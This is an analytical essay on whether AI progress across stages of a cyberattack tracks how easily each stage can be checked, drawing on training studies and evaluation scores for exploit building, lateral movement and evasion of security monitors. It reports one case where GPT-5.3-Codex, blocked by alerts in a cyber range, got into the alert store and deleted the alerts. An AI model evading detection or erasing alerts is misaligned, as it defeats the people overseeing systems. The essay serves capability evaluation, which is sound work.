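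Models can also learn by imitation. In *Verifiability* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes much the same claim as Wei but mentions imitation as a weaker substitute for practice. Normann, Happe and colleagues used both in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) to train a small model in privilege escalation, which means starting from an ordinary user's account on a machine and gaining an administrator's rights. Imitating a stronger model's recorded attempts raised the small model's success rate from 41% to 79%, and practice with rewards then raised it to 93%.

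Imitation therefore produced most of the gain. But Normann and colleagues had kept only the recordings in which the stronger model succeeded, which they identified using a flag in a file that only the administrator could read. Imitation can work without an automatic check only if somebody has already judged the examples or trusts whoever produced them.

### Practice tasks and second tries

The safest of the four premises is that stages differ in checkability. A sanitizer reports a memory error when it detects one, while a defender who detects an intruder may stay silent. Karpathy says that to practise a task, an AI must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. An intruder practising stealth in a real network would meet none of these conditions.

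Stages also differ in how many practice tasks come with a check. Xiaomi trains its models to reproduce known crashes partly because OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. The agent receives the program and the type and location of an error, and must construct an input that causes it. A large C program may have dozens of other ways to crash, so a simple script compares the type and location in the sanitizer's report with the known bug. By contrast, Yang and colleagues used 132 hand-verified checks for logic flaws, which is enough for a test but very few for training on this scale.

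### How much skill carries over

Normann and colleagues left one type of weakness out of the training to test whether the model's skills would transfer to it. To exploit this weakness, the model had to break out of a container, a sealed-off part of a machine, and take over the whole machine. The trained model succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 on each scenario with a type of weakness it had practised. In the failed runs, it recognised the weakness and usually gained administrator rights inside a new container, but couldn't finish the escape.

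Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model, solved this scenario in all ten runs without the special training. The small model probably did poorly because it lacked background knowledge that the larger ones had and that narrow practice didn't provide, rather than because its training transferred poorly.

Xiaomi's results fit this explanation. The company regards crash reproduction as a foundation for building exploits. After training, its large and small models both reproduced about 95% of the crashes in one benchmark, but the large model solved 17.8% of ExploitGym's tasks and the small one 6.0%, compared with 0.2% for Xiaomi's previous model. The training also covered coding and other tasks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practising crash reproduction.

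Coding skill seems to carry over more broadly. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code with reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks. The model improved on six other benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The paper concludes that it had mostly learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts. The largest gain was from 1 to 5 out of 20 long programming jobs. If the model hadn't improved, chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about 9% of the time.

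These benchmarks all involve work that someone could score. The argument also depends on what happens when a model moves from checked to open-ended tasks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained one copy of a small model on maths problems with known answers. They trained another on open-ended conversation, using a reward model, which is a second AI trained to predict which answers people prefer. They then used two tests to measure conversational ability.

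| Training | First conversation test | Second conversation test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths with known answers | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Maths training produced 45% as much improvement as conversation training on the first test and 71% as much on the second, so its benefits carried over only partly. But an AI judged the conversations, and polite conversation is very different from hiding in a network, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how much exploit-building skill would carry over to stealth.

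Agents trained from scratch for network attacks seem to transfer much worse than language models. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) says that agents that rely purely on reinforcement learning have trouble even when the network's layout changes. A language model starts with far more general knowledge, so its skills should carry over better.

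### From a lab check to a real target

The premise about lab checks is strong for vulnerabilities and exploits in widely used software, because an attacker can test them on a private copy. For the stages that Heelan sets apart, the lab check can differ greatly from the field check.

A small calculation shows how much a live search can cost. The agent that succeeds in 1% of its attempts reached 95% in the laboratory because it could fail 299 times. Now suppose that every failure in a real network carries a 3% chance that the defenders end the attack. The chance of ever succeeding is then

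0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 25%.

If the risk is 10% per failure, the chance falls to about 9%. The laboratory result would overstate this agent's success by a factor of four to ten even if the simulated network were otherwise perfect. The loss matters less to an attacker who, as Isosceles' *An Introduction to Exploit Reliability* points out, can move on to a new target.

A lab check can also reward habits that work badly elsewhere. Normann and colleagues gave their model a bonus for gaining an administrator's rights in fewer rounds. Its success on new scenarios peaked at 90% and then fell to 75% as training continued, although success on the training scenarios stayed high. By then, the model often tried familiar exploits before looking for evidence that they would work. In a defended network, each pointless attempt might set off an alert. All the machines in the test were also exploitable,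 so the model never had to recognise a secure machine and leave it alone.

Success also fell without the bonus, from 88% to 83%. This happened because the model had practised on too narrow a set of machines, though the check was accurate throughout.

### AI judges in place of mechanical checks

AI judges may soon be good enough that mechanical checks no longer matter. Yin and colleagues' experiment gives this objection some support, because the model trained on conversation also improved at maths. It scored 79.2% on one maths test, compared with 79.8% for the model trained with known answers, even though its reward model never saw an answer key. *RLPR* (2025) trains models without a separate verifier by rewarding reasoning that makes a known reference answer more probable, but somebody still has to supply that answer.

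AI judges have worked in security too. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), the security researcher Thomas Ptacek describes a method used by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini. Claude looks for a vulnerability starting from each file of a program in turn, and a second run then checks whether each reported flaw is exploitable. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100%. The method also found an SQL injection flaw in Ghost, a publishing system, so it isn't limited to memory errors.

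That is far better than the May scan of curl, where the model only reread the code and one finding in five was a vulnerability. One possible reason is that Claude Code can run programs, so the AI judge in Carlini's second run may have tested the flaws as well as read about them, which would be a mechanical check.

Xiaomi decided against AI judges for crash reproduction because they gave different verdicts on the same input across runs. It does use them to grade code quality, which tests don't fully measure. For some coding tasks, it multiplies the judge's scores by the test result, which is 0 or 1, so an attempt that fails the tests scores zero.

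XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* argues that validation has to happen outside the model, since even a perfect reasoner has no direct access to what happened on a system. XBOW sells such validation, and its claim is too strong for an agent that can run a test and read the result. But an AI judge still needs evidence. An AI that has read a firm's policies may well be able to decide whether the accountant should open Ben's invoice, and Google Cloud describes organisations that connect AI agents to their internal wikis and design documents for such context. An intruder, however, cannot work out by reasoning alone whether one of the defender's analysts has opened an alert. Better AI judges should therefore help much more with logic flaws than with stealth in a real network.

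### A check for almost any stage

A test designer who controls the whole test can build a check for almost any stage. Wei makes the general point that some work in advance, such as writing an answer key, can make a task much easier to check. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* similarly distinguishes problems that a solver can check on the spot from those that need privileged information to check. Unlike field checks, lab checks often rely on privileged information.

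Even a contest between an attacker and a defender can be scored. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents trained against each other in a simple simulated network. The attacker tried to break into services by brute force, and received a large reward for success and a small penalty for each action. The defender could set traps and slow the attacker down. The rewards were zero-sum. Break-ins became much harder when the defender used traps and had a good view of the network. The attacker could learn from its attempts because the simulation scored each one.

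The objection is right that stealth can be checked in a lab in many ways, but a check also has to be practical. If Xiaomi replaced its 25,000 attempts per training step with six-hour runs on a defended cyber range, one step would take about 150,000 hours of range time. Thousands of ranges could share the work, at great expense. A simpler simulation would be much faster, but it would probably leave out the things that get real intruders caught, such as an analyst who knows that nobody in the office works on Sundays. An agent might also learn the habits of one simulated defender and do badly against another.

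So this objection shifts the difficulty to the premise that lab checks can substitute for real-world ones. A designer can score stealth against the defender in the test, but how well that score reflects stealth in a real attack depends on how closely the defender resembles a real one.

### Skill that nobody trained directly

The most serious objection is based on a statement by Carlini and colleagues that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements rather than explicit training. If the model learned to build exploits without being rewarded for it, good exploit checks can't explain how it learned. The same general improvements might also make it better at stages that nobody can check.

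One reply is that developers can train models to code using automatic tests, as Xiaomi does, and that building an exploit is largely programming and debugging. Mythos Preview may therefore have learned much of what it needed from automatic checks on coding tasks. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement, in which the company doesn't say how the model's coding improved.

The other reply is that a model can use a check while it works even if it never trained on one. Mythos Preview used the sanitizer this way. Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), by the company's founder, quotes a security engineer whose agent was told not to run the program it was examining, so it "constructed its own" oracle. An agent that can build its own check doesn't need a developer to think of one first, although it still needs something to observe.

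Both replies seem largely right, but they make the argument harder to test. If automatic checks on coding can explain progress at building exploits, they could also explain progress at any stage that consists mostly of writing code and commands, which describes much of an attack. The argument then predicts slow progress only where the work differs from coding and gives little feedback along the way. Deceiving a particular person is one example, and staying undetected by a real defender is a clearer one.

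A separate explanation is that models have learned from enormous amounts of source code and, as Ptacek notes, every documented type of bug.

### What each version predicts

The argument's predictions depend on which premises hold. If success in the lab is a poor predictor of success in real attacks, then checks available during real attacks matter, and AI should be slower to master stealth. If lab checks are good enough, AI should improve at any stage that has a good simulator. If skill carries over strongly from one stage to another, AI should improve at unchecked stages along with checked ones.

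| Version | Expected progress | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field checks matter | Fast at finding memory errors and building exploits, slow at stealth | AI improves at evading real defenders as fast as it improves at building exploits |
| Lab checks suffice | Fast at any stage with a good simulator, including stealth once realistic defenders are available for practice | A stage stalls although developers have long trained on a good simulator of it |
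| Transfer is strong | All stages rise together as coding and reasoning improve | One stage stands still while successive models improve at the rest |

Progress at building exploits doesn't show which of these versions is right, because all three predict it. Lateral movement is a more useful test, because its individual steps have good checks even in a real network, but a failed step there may be impossible to repeat. If checks in the field matter, agents should improve faster in undefended ranges than in networks where someone responds. Progress at stealth would be the best test, provided that somebody measures it against defenders the model hasn't trained with.

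A model could remain far better at exploits than at stealth while improving steadily at both, so a gap between two stages in a single model isn't evidence against strong transfer. Testing for transfer requires tracking performance on the same stages across several models.

Attackers rarely publish their results, so Heelan suggests watching site reliability engineering, a legal job with a similar problem. These engineers keep a company's live systems running, and they too can make mistakes that no retry will fix, such as deleting the main database. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated this work. If companies start selling agents that do it successfully with general-purpose models, he thinks the same models could probably handle more of an intruder's work inside a network. Such agents would be better evidence about lateral movement than about stealth, since an engineer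 can read all the logs and has no reason to hide.

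## What measurements by stage show

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of stages is a set of tests that the security company Irregular ran on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026. Irregular's "atomic" tasks are short exercises with one objective each, and they fall into three groups. Network attack simulation includes mapping a network and dealing with firewalls and file servers. Vulnerability research and exploitation includes reading code, breaking cryptography and building exploits. Evasion means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools.

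Irregular also used two harder suites. CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks in which the agent has to plan, adapt and recover from failed steps. FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws, and gives the agent an objective that a program can verify.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
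| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra did much better than Sol on most of these tests but no better at evasion. The smaller differences may be noise. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from earlier in 2026, Sol scored 98%, 91% and 56% on the three groups of atomic tasks, four to six points higher than in the later comparison. Similar variation could explain Astra's six-point lead on network tasks, but probably not its 15-point lead on vulnerability tasks.

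FrontierCyber does not score each stage separately, but most of the work is finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On a modern phone, for example, Astra found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. Such permission flaws are often hard to confirm, but here the objective required the agent to alter a particular message, so the test designers had already defined what would count as success.

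A model can succeed on FrontierCyber without discovering the flaw unaided. In one challenge, Sol noticed a bug fix that developers had added to the program's public code 55 minutes before the test began. Sol worked out that the installed version was still vulnerable, and about four hours into the test it had a working exploit.

### The series since April 2025

Scores on the atomic tasks go back further, to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the safety report published with those models, when Irregular was called Pattern Labs. Later ones come from OpenAI's cards for subsequent models and from Irregular's own reports.

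| Model | Network | Vulnerability | Evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, April 2025 | 29% | 29% | 51% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, early 2026 | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | 98% | 91% | 56% |
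| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Evasion had the highest of the three scores in every 2025 test up to November, and the lowest in every test since. In December 2025, the other two scores roughly doubled within a month.

Much of that jump may be due to changes in the test. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 had 50 turns for each task, while GPT-5.2-Codex had up to 1,000 and could condense its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI notes that Irregular had not made full use of this feature with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. More turns help most on long tasks, so evasion scores may have risen less because the evasion tasks were shorter.

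The task set also became harder. The set for o3 had 19 easy, 13 medium and 4 hard tasks. By November it had 18 easy, 17 medium and 6 hard. OpenAI explains that Irregular ran only the medium and hard tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex. The later reports that give a breakdown list no easy tasks either.

Models therefore probably improved somewhat at evasion during 2025, even though the score stayed flat. Suppose half of the evasion tasks in April were easy and o3 succeeded in 80% of its attempts at those. Its average of 51% would then imply a 22% success rate on the harder half. A model that scores 49% on harder tasks alone would succeed at them more than twice as often. The same correction makes the gains in the other two groups even larger.

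The scores since December 2025 are easier to compare, but they vary a lot between runs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Codex's network score fell from 79% to 68% when Irregular retested it. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a related model, scored 100% in the same round. GPT-5.3-Codex then scored 86%, but it ran in different software, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it was worse at attacking networks than GPT-5.2 Thinking.

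Averaging reduces this noise. The table below includes the retests of GPT-5.2-Codex and Sol as well as the result for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

| Average score | Five results, December 2025 to March 2026 | Four results since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 84% | 98% |
| Vulnerability | 76% | 92% |
| Evasion | 51% | 53% |

By this measure, vulnerability work improved by 16 points and network attacks by 14, while evasion improved by only 2. All the models come from OpenAI, and one company designed all the tasks, so the pattern may not hold for other models or tasks.

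### DeepMind's 50 challenges

Google DeepMind's results from early 2025 also had evasion in the lead. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, their 50 challenges and allowed it 30 commands for each attempt. It solved 12 challenges at least once. By type of skill, it solved:

- 40% of the challenges in operational security, which includes evading detection
- 30% in malware development
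- 11% in reconnaissance
- 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities.

This is almost the reverse of what we would expect from checkability. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the operational security tasks were easier partly because they didn't usually need a long series of perfectly typed commands. The model often made small mistakes in commands, and these added up on longer tasks. The percentages are also based on few challenges. For example, 6.25% equals one success in 16, and a second would have doubled it.

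The checkability argument is about how fast agents improve, not how well they perform at first, so evasion's early lead doesn't refute it. An agent can start with high scores on short tasks and then improve slowly. But these results are a reason not to assume that evasion is inherently the hardest kind of work for AI.

Some of the evasion challenges came in two versions, one where the agent could see how the detector worked and one where it couldn't. The table shows how often the model succeeded.

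| Task | Detector visible | Detector hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search files without alerting a process monitor | 50% | 5% |
| Encrypt files without alerting a process monitor | 44% | 10% |
| Search files without alerting Wazuh, a real security product | 10% | 10% |

Against the process monitor, hiding the detector from the model cut its success rate by a factor of four to ten. Against Wazuh, hiding the detector made no difference, and the model rarely succeeded in either version. Each challenge averaged about 25 attempts, so the differences in the first two rows are too large to be chance. An intruder in a real network usually can't see the detector either.

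### The stages side by side

The next table combines Irregular's and DeepMind's scores with results from the earlier stages. "Comparable" means that two models attempted the same or very similar tasks.

| Stage | Lab check | Field check | Earliest comparable score | Latest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Comparison with a complete list | Each entry, but not what is missing | 11% of challenges (Gemini 2.0 Flash, early 2025) | None on the same tasks |
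| Initial access by phishing | Clicks and employees' reports | Clicks | None | 10.4% clicked, against 24.2% for a human's emails (2026) |
| Finding memory errors | Sanitizer report | The same, on a private copy | Crashes at about 4% of entry points (Opus 4.6) | 8.5% (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| Finding logic flaws | A rule written for each known flaw | Whether the attacker got what they wanted | None | 23% of attempts (Opus 4.8, 2026) |
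| Building exploits | Flags and random challenges | The same on a private copy, then a connection from the target | 5.5% (Sol) | 39.0% (Astra, September 2026) |
| Lateral movement | Each step and the route | Each step only | 79% (GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025) | 100% (Astra, September 2026) |
| Staying unnoticed | Matching alerts to actions | Visible reactions, if any | 49% (GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025) | 52% (Astra, September 2026) |
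| Reaching the objective | Flag | The data itself, unless it is a decoy | 0% (GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025) | 59% (Astra, September 2026) |

The phishing figures come from the German university study, the crash figures from Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz projects, and the logic-flaw figure from Yang and colleagues. The exploit figures are for the newer version of ExploitBench. Irregular's network tasks are a proxy for lateral movement, although they also include some reconnaissance. CyScenarioBench is the best available measure for the last row because its scenarios require a whole attack.

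The latest scores can't be ranked against each other. Causing crashes at 8.5% of entry points in heavily tested software is more impressive than scoring 52% on tasks designed to be solvable, because many of those entry points may contain no bug.

The changes over time are more informative. AI improved quickly at finding memory errors and building exploits, which both have good checks that an attacker can also use. Its score for staying unnoticed, which has the weakest check in the field, barely changed. So far, these results are consistent with the argument.

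Long attacks fit this pattern less well, because models have improved at them quickly despite weaker checks. An agent in an unfamiliar network has good checks on its individual steps but a poor one on its overall route, which should slow progress. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex completed no scenarios, GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 11%, Sol 28% and Astra 59%, all within nine months. Both Astra models also reached the objective in every completed run on Zero Energy, where AISI had planted no route and Sol never succeeded.

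Good step checks may be enough when an agent can experiment for hours without anyone interfering. If so, lacking a route check mostly makes the attack slower and more expensive, which matters less as models become faster and cheaper.

### Why evasion lags even in the lab

Irregular's evasion tasks have an automatic score, so a missing lab check can't explain why progress on them is slow.

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex says that the model did worse on tasks requiring sustained orchestration and time-sensitive decisions. Irregular's later reports on GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking also mention quick decisions as a weakness. Sustained orchestration doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for Astra, because Astra scored twice as high as Sol on CyScenarioBench, which requires a great deal of orchestration, but did not improve at evasion. Difficulty with quick decisions could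 still explain that lack of improvement.

Cost doesn't seem to explain the slower progress on evasion either. GPT-5.2-Codex cost $17.90 per success on evasion, $32.80 on network attacks and $5.90 on vulnerability work. Multiplying by the success rates gives about $9, $26 and $5 per attempt. Short evasion tasks are therefore cheaper to practise than the network tasks at which AI improved much faster.

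This seems to conflict with the version of the argument in which lab checks are enough. But that version implies fast progress only if developers train on the tasks, and the existence of a test doesn't mean they do. Irregular keeps its tasks private so that models can't learn them. Developers also have reason not to train a model to hide from security software, whereas finding bugs and writing code have many legitimate uses. Evasion may be lagging because few developers have tried to improve it.

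The evidence fits strong transfer less well. If general improvements in coding and reasoning raised performance at every stage together, evasion should have risen with the other stages between December 2025 and September 2026, but it did not.

The version in which field checks matter predicted the lag, but it doesn't by itself explain low scores in a laboratory. One possible explanation is that the agent lacks the tester's check. A tester may know exactly which actions caused alerts while the agent learns nothing until the attempt is over. With a sanitizer or a login, the agent sees the result at once and can adjust. DeepMind's results with visible and hidden detectors support this explanation, although they come from one old model.

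In one scenario in OpenAI's own cyber range, the agent has to discover the network's detection rules and avoid triggering them. If it triggers too many defences at once, they lock it out temporarily. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking each failed all 16 attempts, although GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the range's 15 scenarios and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11. Sixteen failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%.

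GPT-5.3-Codex at first got through this scenario by an unintended route. It triggered too many alerts and was told that they were blocking it. It then found a way into the system that stored the alerts and deleted them. After OpenAI closed that gap, the model kept trying similar things and failed. Real intruders would rarely be told so clearly that they had set off alerts.

This scenario isn't conclusive, because the same four models also failed another that involves forging a trusted certificate and has no defender of this kind.

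### Stages that nobody measures

Three of the eight rows in the stage table (reconnaissance, phishing and logic flaws) lack either an earlier or a later comparable score. All three depend on facts that a program can't easily check, such as whether a list is complete, how a person will react or what a designer intended. AI may well have become much better at reconnaissance since early 2025 without anyone measuring it, so the missing scores don't mean progress was slow.

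Most of the longer records don't separate the stages. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which sorts cyber tasks by difficulty, says that models could complete apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hard tasks rose from almost nothing in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Both describe fast progress overall, but that progress could come mostly from the stages that are easiest to score.

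When a stage has no measure of its own, developers sometimes use one from another stage. In its system cards from November 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI says that severe attacks require consistency, partly so that the attacker can avoid discovery. It measures consistency by how often a model succeeds on a single attempt in CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications. A model that needs fewer attempts is probably harder to detect, but the test has no defender, so a model could score well using attacks that a real company would easily detect.

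Safety thresholds also give more weight to the checkable stages. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model at this level needs little human guidance to discover new flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems. That concern is sensible, but the definition gives developers more reason to measure how well models find and exploit vulnerabilities than how well they avoid detection.

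### Full marks and uneven difficulty

Sol was already only six points short of 100% on network tasks, so we can't tell whether Astra is slightly or vastly better at them. Tests of exploit building had the same problem until OpenAI built the newer version of ExploitBench. The largest gains in Irregular's comparison were on CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber, but Sol also had the most room to improve on those suites.

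This doesn't explain the flat evasion score, because a score near 50% has plenty of room to rise. We would normally expect an improvement to show most clearly there. Suppose a new model multiplies the odds of success on every task by seven. A task that the old model solved half the time now has odds of seven to one instead of one to one, so its success rate rises by about 38 points, to 88%. A task that the old model solved 85% of the time rises by only about 13 points, to 98%.

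However, an average of 50% can also come from a mixture of very easy and very hard tasks. Suppose the old model solved half the evasion tasks 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. With the same sevenfold improvement, the easy tasks rise to 99.9% and the hard ones to 6.6%. The average rises from 50% to 53%, which is about what Irregular measured.

Astra's results suggest that something like this may be happening. It solved 20 of the 22 atomic tasks at least once and averaged 100% in the two groups other than evasion, so both tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. If each task counts equally, a 52% average with two tasks at zero requires at least five evasion tasks. With exactly five, Astra would have averaged 87% on the other three. In that case, the flat score might reflect the two tasks it never solved more than a general weakness at evasion.

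Those two tasks can probably be solved, because GPT-5.5 and Sol each solved all 22 tasks in the earlier tests, though a single lucky success would be enough to count a task as solved. Publishing each task's success rate, without describing the task, would show which explanation is right.

Difficulty is also hard to match across stages, because nobody knows whether a "medium" evasion task is as hard as a "medium" vulnerability task. The labels can mislead even within one suite. On FrontierCyber, where Irregular predicts the difficulty beforehand, Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard ones. Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, nearly the same share at each level. Neither model solved an Elite challenge.

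Changes to a suite also have a large effect on scores. The same version of Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (about 10%) in its first test and 34 of 226 (15%) in the comparison with Astra.

### The odds of a matching order

If someone had ranked five stages in advance by how easily success can be checked, and AI progress had then followed exactly that order, that would be strong evidence for the argument. Five stages can be ordered in 120 ways, so the ranking would match by chance only once in 120 times.

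The actual evidence is much weaker. Five rows of the stage table have comparable scores, but the scores come from different tasks, periods and developers, so we can't rank the gains. It would be easier to sort the five into three fast stages and two slow ones, but a random split would be correct one time in ten. Irregular's tests compare only three groups, so evasion would come last by chance one time in three.

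Evasion has come last in all six assessments since December 2025. If the assessments were independent and evasion had a one in three chance of coming last in each, the chance of this happening would be one in 3^6 = 729. But the assessments used related models and many of the same tasks. If two unusually hard tasks keep the evasion score low for one model, they will probably do so for the next, and the six results then provide little more evidence than one.
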